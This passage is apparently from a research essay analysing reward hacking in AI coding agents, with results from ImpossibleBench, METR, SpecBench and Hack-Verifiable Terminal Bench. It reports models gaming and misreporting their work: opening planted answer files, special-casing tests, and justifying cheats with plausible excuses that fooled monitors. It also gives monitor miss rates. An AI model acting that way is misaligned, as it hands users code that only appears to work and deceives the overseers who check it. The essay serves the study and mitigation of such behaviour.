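On ordinary tasks, the hack rate rises and then falls as models improve, even though their willingness to hack stays the same. On impossible tasks it only rises, because greater skill can't produce an honest solution. This could be why *ImpossibleBench* found more cheating among stronger models, while the planted shortcuts in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* show no such pattern. Across the 12 models tested there, the hack rate correlates only weakly with the share of games won without hacking (about 0.3, or about 0.1 without the weakest model).

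The same reasoning would explain why models hacked more on harder tasks when shortcuts were planted, but cheated more on the altered versions of easier tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. Opening a file of answers takes the same effort however hard the game is, so difficulty only increases the need to cheat. The altered tasks in *ImpossibleBench* can't be passed without cheating, however easy the original was, and difficulty makes cheating harder because the model must first understand more of the code.

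Stronger models are better at cheating, and developers give them harder tasks, which they are less able to solve without cheating. If developers kept the tasks the same, hacking might decline without any remedy.

*SpecBench* found larger gaps between visible and hidden test scores in weaker models, which seems to contradict the idea that capability increases hacking. But a weak model can get the same gap without gaming the tests if it builds features that fail to work together. *SpecBench* counts both cases as reward hacking because the instructions already required the features to work together. The result therefore shows that visible tests overstate weaker models' performance more, but it is much weaker evidence that those models exploit the tests more.

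### What theory rules out

Some researchers argue that hacking had to persist because no proxy can be perfect. *The Verification Horizon* cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues to support its view that sustained optimization of an imperfect objective makes reward hacking inevitable, but the theorem is narrower than that claim.

The result applies to a fixed environment where the reward depends on the current situation and action, and policies are compared by their average total reward. It assumes that the available policies include every small adjustment to at least one policy's action probabilities. Under these conditions, a proxy can avoid misranking any pair of policies only if the proxy or the true reward is constant, or if both rank all the policies identically.

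The reason is that a policy's average reward is a sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If two reward functions are not equivalent, some small change in these weights raises the average under one and lowers it under the other.

An example with three possible answers shows how demanding this is.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
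|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 0 | 0 |
| Always answer B | 1 | 2 |
| Always answer C | 2 | 3 |
| Answer C 60% of the time and A 40% of the time | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The proxy ranks the three answers correctly but scores the second policy above the fourth, which is truly better, so it is hackable by the theorem's definition. Training on it to the optimum would still produce a policy that always gives answer C, the best possible result.

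So a proxy can be hackable without leading to harmful hacking. When only finitely many policies are compared, useful unhackable proxies always exist. The theorem can explain why no general guarantee emerged, but it can't explain any growth in reward hacking, because it applied equally to the reward models of 2020 and the coding environments of 2026.

### Costs and incentives

Developers might also have left effective remedies unused because those remedies hurt performance. Hiding the tests reduced cheating on *ImpossibleBench* to nearly zero but also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their performance, though they could still write code that recognized particular tests. Useful features can also increase cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit several times and told them which tests had failed, the average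 success rate on solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%, while cheating on tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%.

Lost performance was not always an obstacle to reducing cheating. In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help if a task seemed faulty. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

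Telling a model not to cheat takes even less effort, but the effect varies greatly. METR found that this instruction made almost no difference to o3 on one RE-Bench task. The model still planned a hack in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, a general warning about vulnerabilities cut GPT-5.6 Sol's hack rate from 34.5% to 15.9%, and telling it not to open solution or test files cut the rate to zero. The general warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 47.7% to 59.8%. When the prompt named the forbidden folder, Gemini still opened it in 16.3% of runs.

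More thorough mitigation takes time, as the repairs to SWE-bench Pro V2 did, and can lower published results, as the Qwen team's monitor did. A company that competes on benchmark scores therefore has a reason to avoid it. Users benefit from it, because code that only appears to work is useless to them. METR argues that developers therefore lose business if they leave reward hacking unfixed, and sees its presence in models from several companies as a sign that it is hard to fix.

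The same fact could also mean that every company faces the same pressure for high scores. There is little public evidence that a developer knowingly accepted hacking to protect a benchmark result, and there is some evidence of major repairs. Anthropic, for example, withdrew about half of its computer-use environments from future training runs until it could improve them, although it released the models that had already trained with those environments. Late discovery probably explains more than indifference does, because developers often find a loophole during a run, when undoing its effects is much harder than preventing them would have been.

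### Better detection

Hacking can also seem to grow because people get better at finding it. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) compiles results from Anthropic's model cards, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Mythos Preview, and describes detection methods that improved with each generation. Comparing raw counts from successive cards would therefore be misleading even if the models had not changed.

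*ImpossibleBench* shows how much a better monitor could raise the measured hack rate. Every pass on an impossible task is a cheat, so Zhong and colleagues could count the cheats each monitor missed. On tasks with many files, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50% of cheats and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65%. Switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4 as the monitor would therefore raise the measured hack rate by about a third, even if the monitored model's behaviour stayed the same.

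The cheats the monitor missed often came with a plausible excuse. In one task, the instructions were to replace outdated setting names, but the altered test required giving the old names priority. Claude Opus 4.1 did so and called it backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation. If stronger models write more convincing excuses, this may partly offset improvements in detection.

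METR's methods also missed cases. METR looked for suspiciously high scores and separately used a language model to read transcripts. On one set of runs, both methods caught two hacks, only the transcript review caught another two, and only the score check caught one more. METR concluded that it might be significantly underestimating the problem.

Detection can't explain the whole pattern, though. Any pass on *ImpossibleBench* is a cheat, and the planted files in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* record every access automatically. Such tests found substantial hacking in 2025 and 2026 without relying on anyone's judgment. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* also misses agents that cheat without opening the planted files, so its rates are lower bounds. A change of detector doesn't explain the recent fall in rewarded cheating at Anthropic either, because Anthropic used the same judge for every model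 in that comparison.

### Must verifiers improve with the policy?

The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward can stay effective as policies become more capable, so developers must keep improving their verifiers during training. A verifier guides the policy well at first, but then the policy either exploits the verifier's weaknesses or passes so often that the reward no longer separates good work from better work. An improved verifier restores useful guidance until the policy catches up again.

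The team thinks a verifier must be cheap enough for large-scale training, reflect what the user wants, and resist exploitation by the policy, and that few verifiers do all three. Unit tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of the user's intention. Language-model judges are cheap and cover more of it but are easier to exploit. Human experts judge the user's intention well and are hard to exploit, but they cost too much.

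Its experiments on web pages illustrate the second weakness. When a judge inspected only the code and screenshots, the policy learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. The team then built a judge that clicked buttons, filled in forms and scrolled through the page in a real browser. With this judge, the code stayed at a stable length and the policy did better on test tasks. Because the new judge followed the same procedure throughout, the result supports better verifiers more than constant updating.

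The team's coding experiment has a similar limitation, because it compared a regularly updated monitor with no monitor. To show that the updates mattered, the team would also have needed a run with a fixed monitor.

A fixed verifier that kept working as policies improved would count against the claim. Researchers could freeze a verifier, train a series of increasingly strong policies against it for a long time, and measure true performance with an exact check not used in training. They would need to choose the policies' strength and the training length in advance, or a defender of the claim could reply that a slightly stronger policy would have found the loophole. Zhang's experiment with weak test suites is a small example of such a result. The share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones stayed roughly constant over 400 steps, but the models were too small to settle the question.

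Formal proof is probably the most promising candidate for a lasting verifier. The Qwen team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves as specified. But a verifier can require a proof of correctness with each program. It will reject some correct programs, but it will accept a wrong one only if the proof checker has a bug or the formal specification fails to express what the designers wanted. A mistake in the specification would still allow hacking. For tasks with a complete and simple specification, a fixed verifier that requires proofs might last indefinitely.

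The claim would also be weaker if updating the verifier failed to help. Each update covers the hacks that reviewers noticed, and penalizing those could leave the policy with the ones they missed. METR prefers to use a monitor to find exploits and then fix the scoring code, without penalizing the policy when the monitor catches it. The verifier would still improve along with the policy, but training would not directly reward the policy for hiding its hacks from the monitor.
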